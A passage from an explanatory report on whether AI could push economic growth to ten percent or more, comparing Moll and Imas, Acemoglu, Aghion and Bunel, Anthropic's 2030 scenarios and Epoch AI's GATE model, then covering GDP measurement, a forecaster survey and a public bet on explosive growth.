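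Scarce land, energy or equipment could stop growth early. Cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of the world's habitable land, so the paper estimates that output could rise about a hundredfold before land became a hard limit, even if land use became no more efficient. At ten percent growth a year, that would take 48 years. On equipment, the paper cites China's boom, as Davidson did, and adds that growth there reached about 15 percent in individual years, half the threshold for explosive growth.

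If AI systems can't be trusted to follow instructions, people would need to check their work. According to the paper, this could leave a quarter of tasks unautomated. At an elasticity of one third, output would then rise eightfold, and growth would average ten percent a year if that rise took 22 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human tasks. They consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low.

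### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas show that an ordinary textbook Solow model, with harmless-looking numbers, can produce an AI-driven explosion. They are also enthusiastic about the technology, and cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, as a sign that an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But they think growth above ten percent is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. For double-digit growth, they argue, five assumptions all have to hold:

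1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

Listing assumptions like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 33 percent of the time. But these five are connected, because AI that could automate research would presumably also find ways to automate more of everything else. Not all of the assumptions are necessary either, since growth in the worked example reaches 14.9 percent for ten years without any speed-up in research.

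Moll and Imas have their best evidence on **fast automation**. AI's abilities have improved rapidly while US growth has stayed near 2 percent, and the effects so far are concentrated in certain industries. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) describes a two-speed American expansion in which industries that use AI heavily are growing quickly while construction and manufacturing lag. Spending on information-processing equipment and software was 16.5 percent higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. The OECD's estimates for the coming decade, reproduced in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026), differ between slow, medium and fast adoption, so a forecaster who knew exactly what AI could do would still have to guess how quickly firms would use it.

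Someone expecting faster growth could answer that a few years of slow adoption is weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt AI that needs less help from people. A firm has to reorganise its work to use a chatbot well, but it might be able to hire an AI worker much as it hires a person. Moll and Imas, however, argue that adding AI to the economy differs from adding a million new workers.

Companies are building as if they expect a boom. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports capital spending by the largest cloud companies of about $380 billion for 2025, $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. Doubling investment in a year is extraordinary for an industry of this size, but the 2026 increase equals only about 1.25 percent of a $30 trillion economy, and part of the money buys equipment from abroad. The build-out can't bring the United States anywhere near ten percent growth by itself,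 so the rest would have to come from what the data centres do once they are running.

Spending on AI suggests that investors expect large gains. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer larger productivity gains from this spending than economists get by adding up the tasks AI can do. Windfall Trust cautions that the inference needs strong assumptions about market power, the probability of a boom and the cost of expanding quickly. Investors can also be wrong. Construction takes time too, and Capital Economics, a consultancy, mentions long project timelines in EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Those timelines would cushion a downturn but also limit how fast the build-out can speed up.

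**Continued spending.** Moll and Imas expect people to keep wanting things that AI can't fully supply, including messy jobs, goods that depend on a human relationship, and scarce physical inputs. Childcare and live sport are plausible examples. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would value only 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks exclusively from another person. With an elasticity of 0.7, that share would let output rise more than a thousandfold.

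Their reply depends on displaced workers moving into the jobs that remain, and the table shows how much of the gain disappears if they don't. A software engineer can retrain as a nursery worker, but probably not within a year or two, so the optimists' case looks stronger over the long run than over the next decade.

Demand could also hold growth back, since it is unclear what people would want so much more of. *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), by the economist Diane Coyle of the Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that growth reflects the satisfaction of human needs and wants. Yet most studies of AI look only at how much it could produce. New products also might not show up as rapid GDP growth. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) argues that even full automation could raise or lower measured growth once people can buy goods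 that didn't exist before. Statisticians weight each product by what people spend on it, so if buyers keep moving from products that have become cheap to new ones that are still scarce, measured growth can be modest while people become much better off.

When automation takes away wages, the income still goes to owners of capital, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes. This weakens the popular argument that automation will leave too few buyers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes a version of that argument from the writer Martin Ford, who says that mass production must decline once the people who buy its products lose their wages to automation.

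Very high investment could itself hold back growth by leaving too little consumer demand. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output going to investment and shrink the consumer market from which AI innovators earn their returns. If ten percent growth required the United States to invest 45 percent of its GDP, that market would shrink considerably as a share of the economy, and companies might stop developing AI before growth reached ten percent. Companies are still investing heavily in AI, so the evidence on investment favours the optimists for now, but this could change once the companies need customers to pay for that investment.

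**Cyber incidents.** Weak links make cyber incidents more dangerous, because damage to one essential service can stop many others from working. Charles Jones gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. But an attack would have to permanently destroy about 9 percent of output to cut average growth over a decade from 10 percent to 9. It could reduce growth more indirectly, by frightening governments into restricting AI.

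AI has made its most visible progress in automating research, and Davidson and colleagues show how this automation could become self-reinforcing. Yet solving a famous problem in mathematics adds almost nothing to GDP until someone makes a product from the solution. Jones observes that computers have long inverted matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

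Moll and Imas's case is therefore strongest for the near term. To average ten percent growth over the next 15 years, automation would have to reach physical work and slow-moving industries almost immediately, and workers would have to change jobs just as quickly. Over 40 or 50 years, most of these obstacles look much weaker.

### Which historical patterns would break

Each theory treats some regularities of the past as permanent and others as side effects of an economy that depended on people.

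| Theory | What would no longer hold | What would still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour (Trammell and Korinek) | Steady growth and a stable split of income between capital and labour | Growth depends on saving and on how productive machines are |
| A growing AI workforce (Erdil and Besiroglu) | The supply of workers grows only as fast as the population | Countries save about as much as they do now |
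| Automated research (Davidson and colleagues) | The number of people limits research | Ideas get harder to find |
| One-off automation (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Major technologies take many decades to spread | Growth slows once the change is complete |
| Weak links (Jones and Tonetti) | Growth stays at 2 percent, though the change takes decades | Slowly improving tasks hold back total output |
| The 4–5 percent baseline (Moll and Imas) | Growth stays at 2 percent | New technology affects growth only after long delays |

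The split of income between capital and labor may be the easiest of these patterns to watch. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the capital share in American private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. Nearly all of that rise came before modern AI was in wide use. At the same pace, the share would take more than a century to reach 90 percent, the level at which the simple Solow model gives ten percent growth.

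## Numerical projections of AI-driven growth compared with the historical record

Growth theory allows ten percent growth if AI takes over enough work quickly enough, but it doesn't predict how much work AI will take over, or when. Economists' projections range from about 2 percent growth a year to more than 20. Most of the difference comes from a few openly stated assumptions, so readers can check what each projection would require and whether any economy has done it before.

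### Where US growth stands now

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The economy grew by about 1.1 percent in the quarter itself.

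U.S. GDP grew at a rate of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, and 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). Over the full year, then, GDP rose by roughly 2.2 percent, close to its usual pace. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) shows estimates from early data pointing to slower growth of 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter.

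Productivity growth looks somewhat better. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a weak decade, but only to about its average since 1947.

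### The same formula with two sets of inputs

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives the best-known low estimate, which relies on Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a cost saving in a small part of the economy raises TFP by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For example, halving the cost of something that makes up 2 percent of GDP raises TFP by about 1 percent.

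To apply this to AI, Acemoglu multiplies four numbers:

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks AI could affect × share of those tasks where using AI pays × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost

Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got a result ten times as large. The table takes its values from the comparison in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

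| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Extra TFP growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is more than three times as large as Acemoglu's, but the differences multiply.

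They disagree most about the share of tasks AI could affect. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study that rated individual tasks, while Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from one that looked at the abilities each job needs. The second input, the share of suitable tasks that would be cost-effective to automate, comes from research on computer vision, which put it at only 23 percent at the prices of the time. Acemoglu kept that figure for the whole decade, while Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, which raises it to about 50 percent. Their assumption is more convincing because AI is likely to get cheaper over ten years.

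To estimate the savings, Acemoglu averaged two experiments with office workers and customer service staff. Aghion and Bunel added a third with programmers, who gained more. When they tried the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, their estimates of extra TFP growth ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

Investment raises AI's effect on GDP. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* reports that Acemoglu expects AI to raise GDP by about 1.1 percent in total over ten years, or 1.8 percent at most. Acemoglu thinks even this may be optimistic, because the experiments behind the estimate tested tasks that are easy to learn and check. AI may save less on harder tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough.

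The formula can't produce ten percent growth with savings of this size. If AI could affect every task in the economy and were profitable to use for all of them, a 40 percent saving would raise TFP by about 23 percent, or roughly 2 points a year over ten years. GDP growth would rise by about 3.5 points once investment had caught up, but it would still be below 6 percent.

Acemoglu's estimate is therefore good evidence about AI that helps people work somewhat faster, which is what the experiments measured, but weak evidence about AI that does whole jobs by itself. Such AI could save far more than 40 percent per task, and Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate as the changes get larger.

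Aghion and Bunel also used past technologies to estimate AI's effect on growth. Electricity raised European productivity growth from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–32. Computers and the internet raised American productivity growth from 1.4 percent in 1984–95 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007. If AI did as much as either, it would add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. In both earlier cases, growth later fell below its starting rate.

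### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scenarios for the US economy up to 2030 that Anthropic published in September 2026.

The first step resembles Acemoglu's formula. AI affects some share of the tasks people do, firms use it for some of that work, and it saves a certain amount each time. In the substantial scenario, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, so TFP rises by about 3 percent. (The 0.6 is labour's share of income, and the 0.45 is the saving expressed as a logarithm.)

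Next, the model calculates how much work moves from people to machines, how much capital the economy adds in response, and how many displaced workers find other jobs. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks AI can't do limit growth.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
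| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
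| TFP growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

(The growth rates are logarithmic. The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent is equivalent to compound growth of 16.6 percent.)

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks and firms used it for a tenth of that work, or about 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share rises more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

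Most of the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from capital. Total factor productivity is 13.4 percent higher at the end than it would be without AI. By a rough calculation, the extra machines and buildings add about another 20 percent to GDP, and higher unemployment reduces it by about 4 percent.

Faster research contributes almost nothing, which is surprising because much of the theory depends on it. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

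In the extreme scenario, wages in management, professional, sales and office jobs end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and almost 18 percent of workers from those jobs are unemployed. Wages in other occupations are about a third higher. Total income from work is almost the same as without AI, so owners of capital receive virtually all the gains.

The model leaves out robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also omits recessions, financial crises and the possibility that lost wages reduce spending and cause more layoffs. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres. Robots would make growth faster, while most of the other omitted factors would slow it. Some of the outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

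The scenarios barely differ before 2028, so current US growth can't show which is most accurate. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should reveal how quickly AI is improving and spreading. Until then, measures of how much work firms give to AI may be more informative than GDP.

### Whether the extreme scenario amounts to sustained growth

The 15.4 percent figure describes only the last year of the scenario. For the whole period, the paper's GDP index gives a lower rate. The index is 100 at the start of 2024 and 149.3 at the start of 2030. At ordinary growth it would have been about 104 at the start of 2026, so the average over the four years from 2026 to 2030 is:

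(149.3 / 104.1)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1 = 9.4 percent a year

The dollar figures behind Jack Clark's remarks to the IMF and World Bank give the same result. Anthropic puts GDP in the extreme scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices, so inflation accounts for none of the increase. If growth is measured from mid-2026 instead, GDP rises 40 percent in three and a half years, or about 10 percent a year.

Even Anthropic's most extreme scenario therefore averages slightly under ten percent growth, and it covers only four of the eight years needed to count as sustained growth. The economy would have to grow by 10.6 percent a year for another four years to meet that standard. Growth in the scenario is well above that rate by 2030, so the economy could still meet the standard if growth slowed modestly afterward.

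A bigger problem is that AI would be running out of office work to take over. The model limits AI to cognitive jobs, which make up 62.4 percent of employment. If AI's capabilities and use kept spreading along the same curves, AI would be doing about 60 percent of all work by 2034. Further growth would then have to come from robots or from AI getting better at work it was already doing.

### How much the extreme scenario would have to invest

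The model assumes that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns, without calculating whether people would save enough to pay for the new capital. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide this much capital. They chose a high figure because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance from around the world and build in a year or two.

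The required investment can be estimated from the published results. The model starts with capital worth 3.5 times GDP, 5 percent of which wears out each year. Without AI, investment has to be 24.5 percent of GDP. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock grows from 3.5 to almost 5.9 times mid-2026 GDP by the start of 2030. If it grows steadily over that period, investment has to average about 76 percent of GDP to cover both the increase and the replacement of worn-out capital.

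The paper also reports results for different capital supply assumptions, which give the following averages for the extreme scenario:

| Rise in capital for each 1% rise in its earnings | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Average growth, 2026–30 | Investment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | 7.0% | 56% of GDP |
| 3% (main version) | +32.4% | 9.4% | 76% of GDP |
| 6% | +37.2% | 10.4% | 84% of GDP |
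| Unlimited | +43.3% | 11.6% | 96% of GDP |

(The last two columns are calculations from the paper's results.)

The United States now invests a little over a fifth of its GDP, and Singapore reached 47 percent at its peak. No country on record has come near 76 percent. Foreign money could cover part of the gap, and if computers kept getting cheaper, each dollar would buy more capital, but neither seems likely to close a gap this wide in four years. The substantial scenario needs investment of about 38 percent of GDP, close to what China has managed.

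This seriously weakens the extreme scenario as a description of the next four years. It matters less over a longer period, because building the same capital stock over ten years would take a much smaller share of GDP each year. The paper says a future version will connect the return on capital to the economy's growth rate.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has published a much more optimistic model of the world economy. *GATE* (2025) links three parts in a loop:

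1. Spending on chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the software.
2. More effective compute lets AI do more kinds of task, and increases the number of AI workers available for each one.
3. These workers raise output, and the economy invests part of the increase in more AI.

In the model, an imaginary planner who knows the future perfectly decides how much to invest to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over time. The model therefore shows how people might invest if they fully believed in AI, and isn't a forecast of what companies will do.

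Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

The simple economy without capital, used earlier to explain bottlenecks, can produce growth close to the 20 percent figure. GATE's default setting implies an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. At that elasticity, making 30 percent of tasks free multiplies the simple economy's output by about 2.5 if the displaced workers move to other tasks. Spread over five years, that is almost 20 percent growth a year. If the workers don't move, output rises by 73 percent, or 11.6 percent a year.

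Growth depends less on the share of work AI does than on how fast that share rises. In the final year of Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI's share of all work rises from about 17 percent to 30 percent, which is why growth reaches 15.4 percent. If the same rise took 20 years, growth would be far lower.

### Why GATE's authors doubt its numbers

Potlogea and Ho call their own default results "far too aggressive to be plausible". The model has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. To see what might slow it down, they added three brakes:

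- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they do less of it.
- Investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks.
- People who lose their work to AI never move to other tasks.

With all three brakes, the world economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and growth passes 30 percent at around full automation. The third brake is deliberately pessimistic, so this result is stronger than the default one. But the calculation counts a task as automated once AI can do it, and leaves out the years firms might take to start using AI for it.

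GATE's predictions about investment have already proved far too high. The model's recommended spending on AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, and still about 15 percent with the first two brakes. Actual spending was below 1 percent, even on generous definitions. Potlogea and Ho suggest several explanations, including fear of regulation and uncertainty about robots, but say they can't identify the main one.

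The GATE paper concludes that the world is probably investing too little in AI. But investors may know about obstacles that the model leaves out, and those obstacles would also make growth lower than it projects. The model's near-term growth figures can't be right if its investment figures are off by a factor of more than 20, because in the model the investment produces the growth.

Some critics think GATE is too cautious because it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software very rapidly without extra hardware, and because it leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. Potlogea and Ho think it is a mistake to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

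### How the projections compare with the record

The table applies the same tests to the projections. For Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel, it adds the effects they estimate to ordinary growth of 2 percent and uses the same ratio of capital to GDP as Anthropic's model. GATE's TFP figures assume that capital grows as fast as output.

| Projection | Growth rate | Eight years at ten percent | Rise in growth | Investment as a share of output | TFP growth |
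|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | No | 0.1 points | 25% | 1.1% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 3.2% | No | 1.2 points | 29% | 1.7% |
| Anthropic, modest | 2.4% | No | 0.4 points | 27% | 1.2% |
| Anthropic, substantial | 5.4% | No | 3.4 points | 38% | 2.3% |
| Anthropic, extreme | 15.4% | Stops after four | 13.4 points in 3.5 years | 76% | 7.3% |
| GATE, default, 2027 | 23% | Not reported | About 20 points in two years | 24% on AI alone | 10–14% |
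| GATE with three brakes, 40% automated | 12% | Not reported | About 9 points | Not reported | 5–7% |

The first three projections are well within the historical range, and the substantial scenario is at the edge of it. Its 5.4 percent growth would exceed the best year of the 1990s boom, 4.7 percent in 1999, but the United States averaged 5.0 percent for a decade from 1958. Its TFP growth of 2.3 percent would only slightly exceed the rate in the postwar boom.

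The extreme scenario and GATE project growth far above anything seen in peacetime. Korinek and colleagues call growth of 15.4 percent "unprecedented", which overlooks the Second World War, when US growth doubled in a single year and was even higher from 1941 to 1943. But the wartime boom put millions of unemployed people to work. In Anthropic's scenario unemployment rises, so the growth has to come from machines and productivity.

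### Whether the usual comparisons are fair

In her essay for the Bennett School of Public Policy, Diane Coyle compares the extreme scenario with the growth that turned China from a poor farming country into a high-technology economy over a quarter of a century. The scenario's average growth of 9.4 percent a year is close to China's long-run rate, but the comparison works less well for the final year. Growth of 10 percent a year for 25 years multiplies output by about 11, while the scenario's final rate would multiply it by 47 over the same period.

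The comparison also leaves out that China was catching up and that the United States would have to invest almost twice as large a share of its GDP. China's boom is not evidence that AI would give a rich country enough worthwhile things to build.

Potlogea and Ho similarly describe GATE's 12 percent growth as comparable to East Asia's peak rates. But GATE models the whole world, which has never grown nearly that fast.

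Comparisons with past inventions are more accurate. Axios likens the substantial scenario to the arrival of the internet and electricity at once. Those two waves together added 2.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth, according to Aghion and Bunel's figures. The substantial scenario adds about 2.3 points a year to GDP growth between mid-2026 and 2030, so the comparison is reasonably accurate. Anthropic compares the modest scenario to the internet, but that scenario adds less than half a point a year, about half of what Aghion and Bunel attribute to computers and the internet.

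### What GDP would miss

AI could make people better off in ways that GDP doesn't record, because GDP mostly counts things people pay for. If a family replaces a $2,000-a-year tutor with a free chatbot, GDP falls by $2,000 until the family spends the money on something else and the tutor finds other work, even though the child may be learning just as much. Anthropic's model leaves out the value of AI that people use at home, partly because so little of it appears in GDP.

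Falling prices are harder to deal with. Coyle cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that buying an hour of good reading light took about three hours of work in the mid-19th century and less than half a second by the late 20th. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing 0.5 percent. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same way if the technology succeeds.

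An example shows how much the choice of prices can matter. Suppose AI services make up 1 percent of an economy, and their output rises a hundredfold while their price falls by 99 percent, so people spend the same amount on them. Nothing else changes.

| Method | Measured growth |
|---|---|
| Value everything at the old prices | 99% |
| Value everything at the new prices | 1.0% |
| Update the prices continuously | 4.7% |

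American statisticians use something close to the third method, which is the most sensible of the three. Under this method, a very large increase in AI output may raise measured GDP by only a few percent in total, spread over the years the increase takes. Forecasters would get a much larger number if they multiplied future AI output by today's prices, or valued each AI worker at the salary of the person it replaced.

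The third method only works if statisticians notice the price falling. If a $20 subscription gives access to a much better model than it did a year ago, the effective price has dropped even though the bill hasn't changed. If statisticians miss the improvement, measured GDP growth will be too low.

### What GDP could overstate

GDP counts a data centre when a company builds it, whether or not it later proves useful. A construction boom can therefore raise growth for several years before AI has made any other business more productive. Brown attributes the upward revision to third-quarter growth in 2026 partly to stronger investment in AI and software.

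Imports limit this effect. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $6 billion of that goes on foreign chips, American GDP rises by only $4 billion. Some popular measures include spending on imports, so they can exaggerate the boom. Spending by American households and private investors, for example, rose at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter, while GDP, which excludes imports, rose by 4.3 percent.

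GDP also doesn't subtract the value of equipment that wears out. If a company has to replace its chips every five years, each new batch counts as output even though the company has no more working chips than before. An economy that relied heavily on short-lived computers would have to spend more of its GDP on replacing them. Net domestic product, which subtracts this wear and tear, would be a better guide to how much people could consume.

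Measurement problems could easily make 9 percent growth look like 11 percent, or the reverse, but they are unlikely to make 10 percent growth look like 2 percent. For that to happen, statisticians would have to miss about $2.4 trillion of American output in the first year and a larger amount every year after that.

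## What forecasters, bettors and financial markets expect

Growth models show what would happen if AI took over a given amount of work by a given date, but not how likely that is. Surveys, bets and bond prices show how likely people think it is. They count as separate evidence only if those people are relying on more than the record of past growth.

### A survey of 560 people

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI experts came from AI companies and policy research. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

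Respondents first estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that would take five days, and robots can wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person.

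On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. Respondents then forecast US growth, both overall and under each scenario.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | 80 percent range for 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
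|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

(The figures are medians for average yearly growth in total GDP.)

Even assuming rapid AI progress, no group's median forecast is close to ten percent. The economists nonetheless expect faster growth than most official forecasters do. Eight of the nine other forecasts the institute collected for 2025–29 were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and the two it found for the late 2040s were 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

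The range of 1 to 7 percent describes a typical economist's uncertainty, so it leaves out economists with more extreme views. When the institute pooled all the economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress, growth in the late 2040s had a one in ten chance of exceeding 8.4 percent, so the chance of ten percent growth was lower still. Since the chance of rapid progress was 14 percent, this scenario adds less than 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability of ten percent growth. The true figure could be higher, because economists who expect rapid progress may also expect it to have a larger effect. AI that advances slowly until 2030 could also transform the economy by 2045. In the AI experts' pooled forecasts, ten percent growth had at least a one in ten chance.

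The economists' productivity forecasts help explain their caution. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, well short of the 4.3 to 5.7 percent that ten percent growth would require. They also expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. That would shrink the workforce by about 0.5 percent a year relative to the population, so part of the output AI added would only replace the work of people who had left.

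### The forecasters' reasons

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that technology spreads slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. Others mentioned ageing, lower immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because "there is no historical precedent for this", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

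These answers overlap heavily with the historical argument. The institute also gave respondents historical data before they made their forecasts, so the four groups' forecasts of 2.4 or 2.5 percent aren't independent confirmations. The concerns about ageing, energy and chips add more, because they identify obstacles that might slow growth whatever happened in the past.

The institute also looked at the respondents whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth. Some expected scientific breakthroughs big enough to outweigh everything holding growth back. Others thought US GDP might stop being a useful measure, since statisticians might not count output in space and the United States might no longer exist. These arguments rely little on past growth, but they leave out how a breakthrough would spread through the whole economy within a few years.

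The survey has weaknesses too. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the institute contacted completed it. Just two of the 69 economists came from the institute's pool of well-known names, which included Nobel Prize winners. The institute gave prizes for the best explanations rather than the most accurate forecasts. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with much shorter horizons than 25 years. The survey closed in February 2026, so the answers don't reflect later developments in AI.

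### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

Cunningham compared 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. In ten of them, AI adds 1.5 percentage points or less to annual growth. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, forecasts an addition of 2.5 points, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek forecast 2.8. The two highest figures are 18 percent, from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 percent, from Epoch AI's GATE model. Both figures are for total growth, so AI's contribution is a few points smaller.

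The low forecasts are less independent than they look. Estimates for Europe by researchers at the IMF and the European Central Bank use Acemoglu's method, and the IMF estimate also uses nearly the same inputs as his. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which adds 0.15 points, takes the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate from the same computer vision study Acemoglu used. The BIS took its productivity assumption partly from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and colleagues. If the computer vision study is a poor guide to modern AI, several of these forecasts are too low for the same reason.

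The highest forecasts are not straightforward predictions either. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent by assuming that AI will be able to do all human work within 20 years, and their paper also includes a scenario in which it never can. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, wrote that "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" in the United States over the next ten years.

Cunningham argues that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this because every respondent to the survey forecast growth under the same three scenarios. It found instead that respondents' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

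The survey result is persuasive because the gap between it and Korinek and Suh's model is so large. Economists who assumed that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030 still forecast growth of 3.5 percent, while the model gives 18 percent. Different assumptions about AI may explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Korinek and Suh assume that AI can do every task, while the survey's rapid scenario assumes this only for most tasks. If the remaining tasks are bottlenecks, this difference could account for many percentage points of growth.

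Newer work hasn't closed the gap. In May 2026, Shenk traced the gap to three assumptions, each of which implies predictions that people can already test. Anthropic's scenarios, published in September, range from 2.4 to 15.4 percent growth using the same economic model.

### A bet at four to one

One of these disagreements led to a bet on explosive growth. Moll proposed it on the social network X on August 14, 2026, and the parties settled the terms over the next two days. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of them. In total, $60,000 is staked on explosive growth and $240,000 against it.

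MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per head climbs at least 15 percent above its year-earlier peak by the end of 2033. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* also cover the practical details:

- The official figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the bet ends as soon as a qualifying quarter appears.
- If a figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate for that quarter. Revisions after the bet has ended don't count.
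- The stakes rise with consumer prices. Nobody has to set the money aside in advance, so the bet depends on the parties' reputations.
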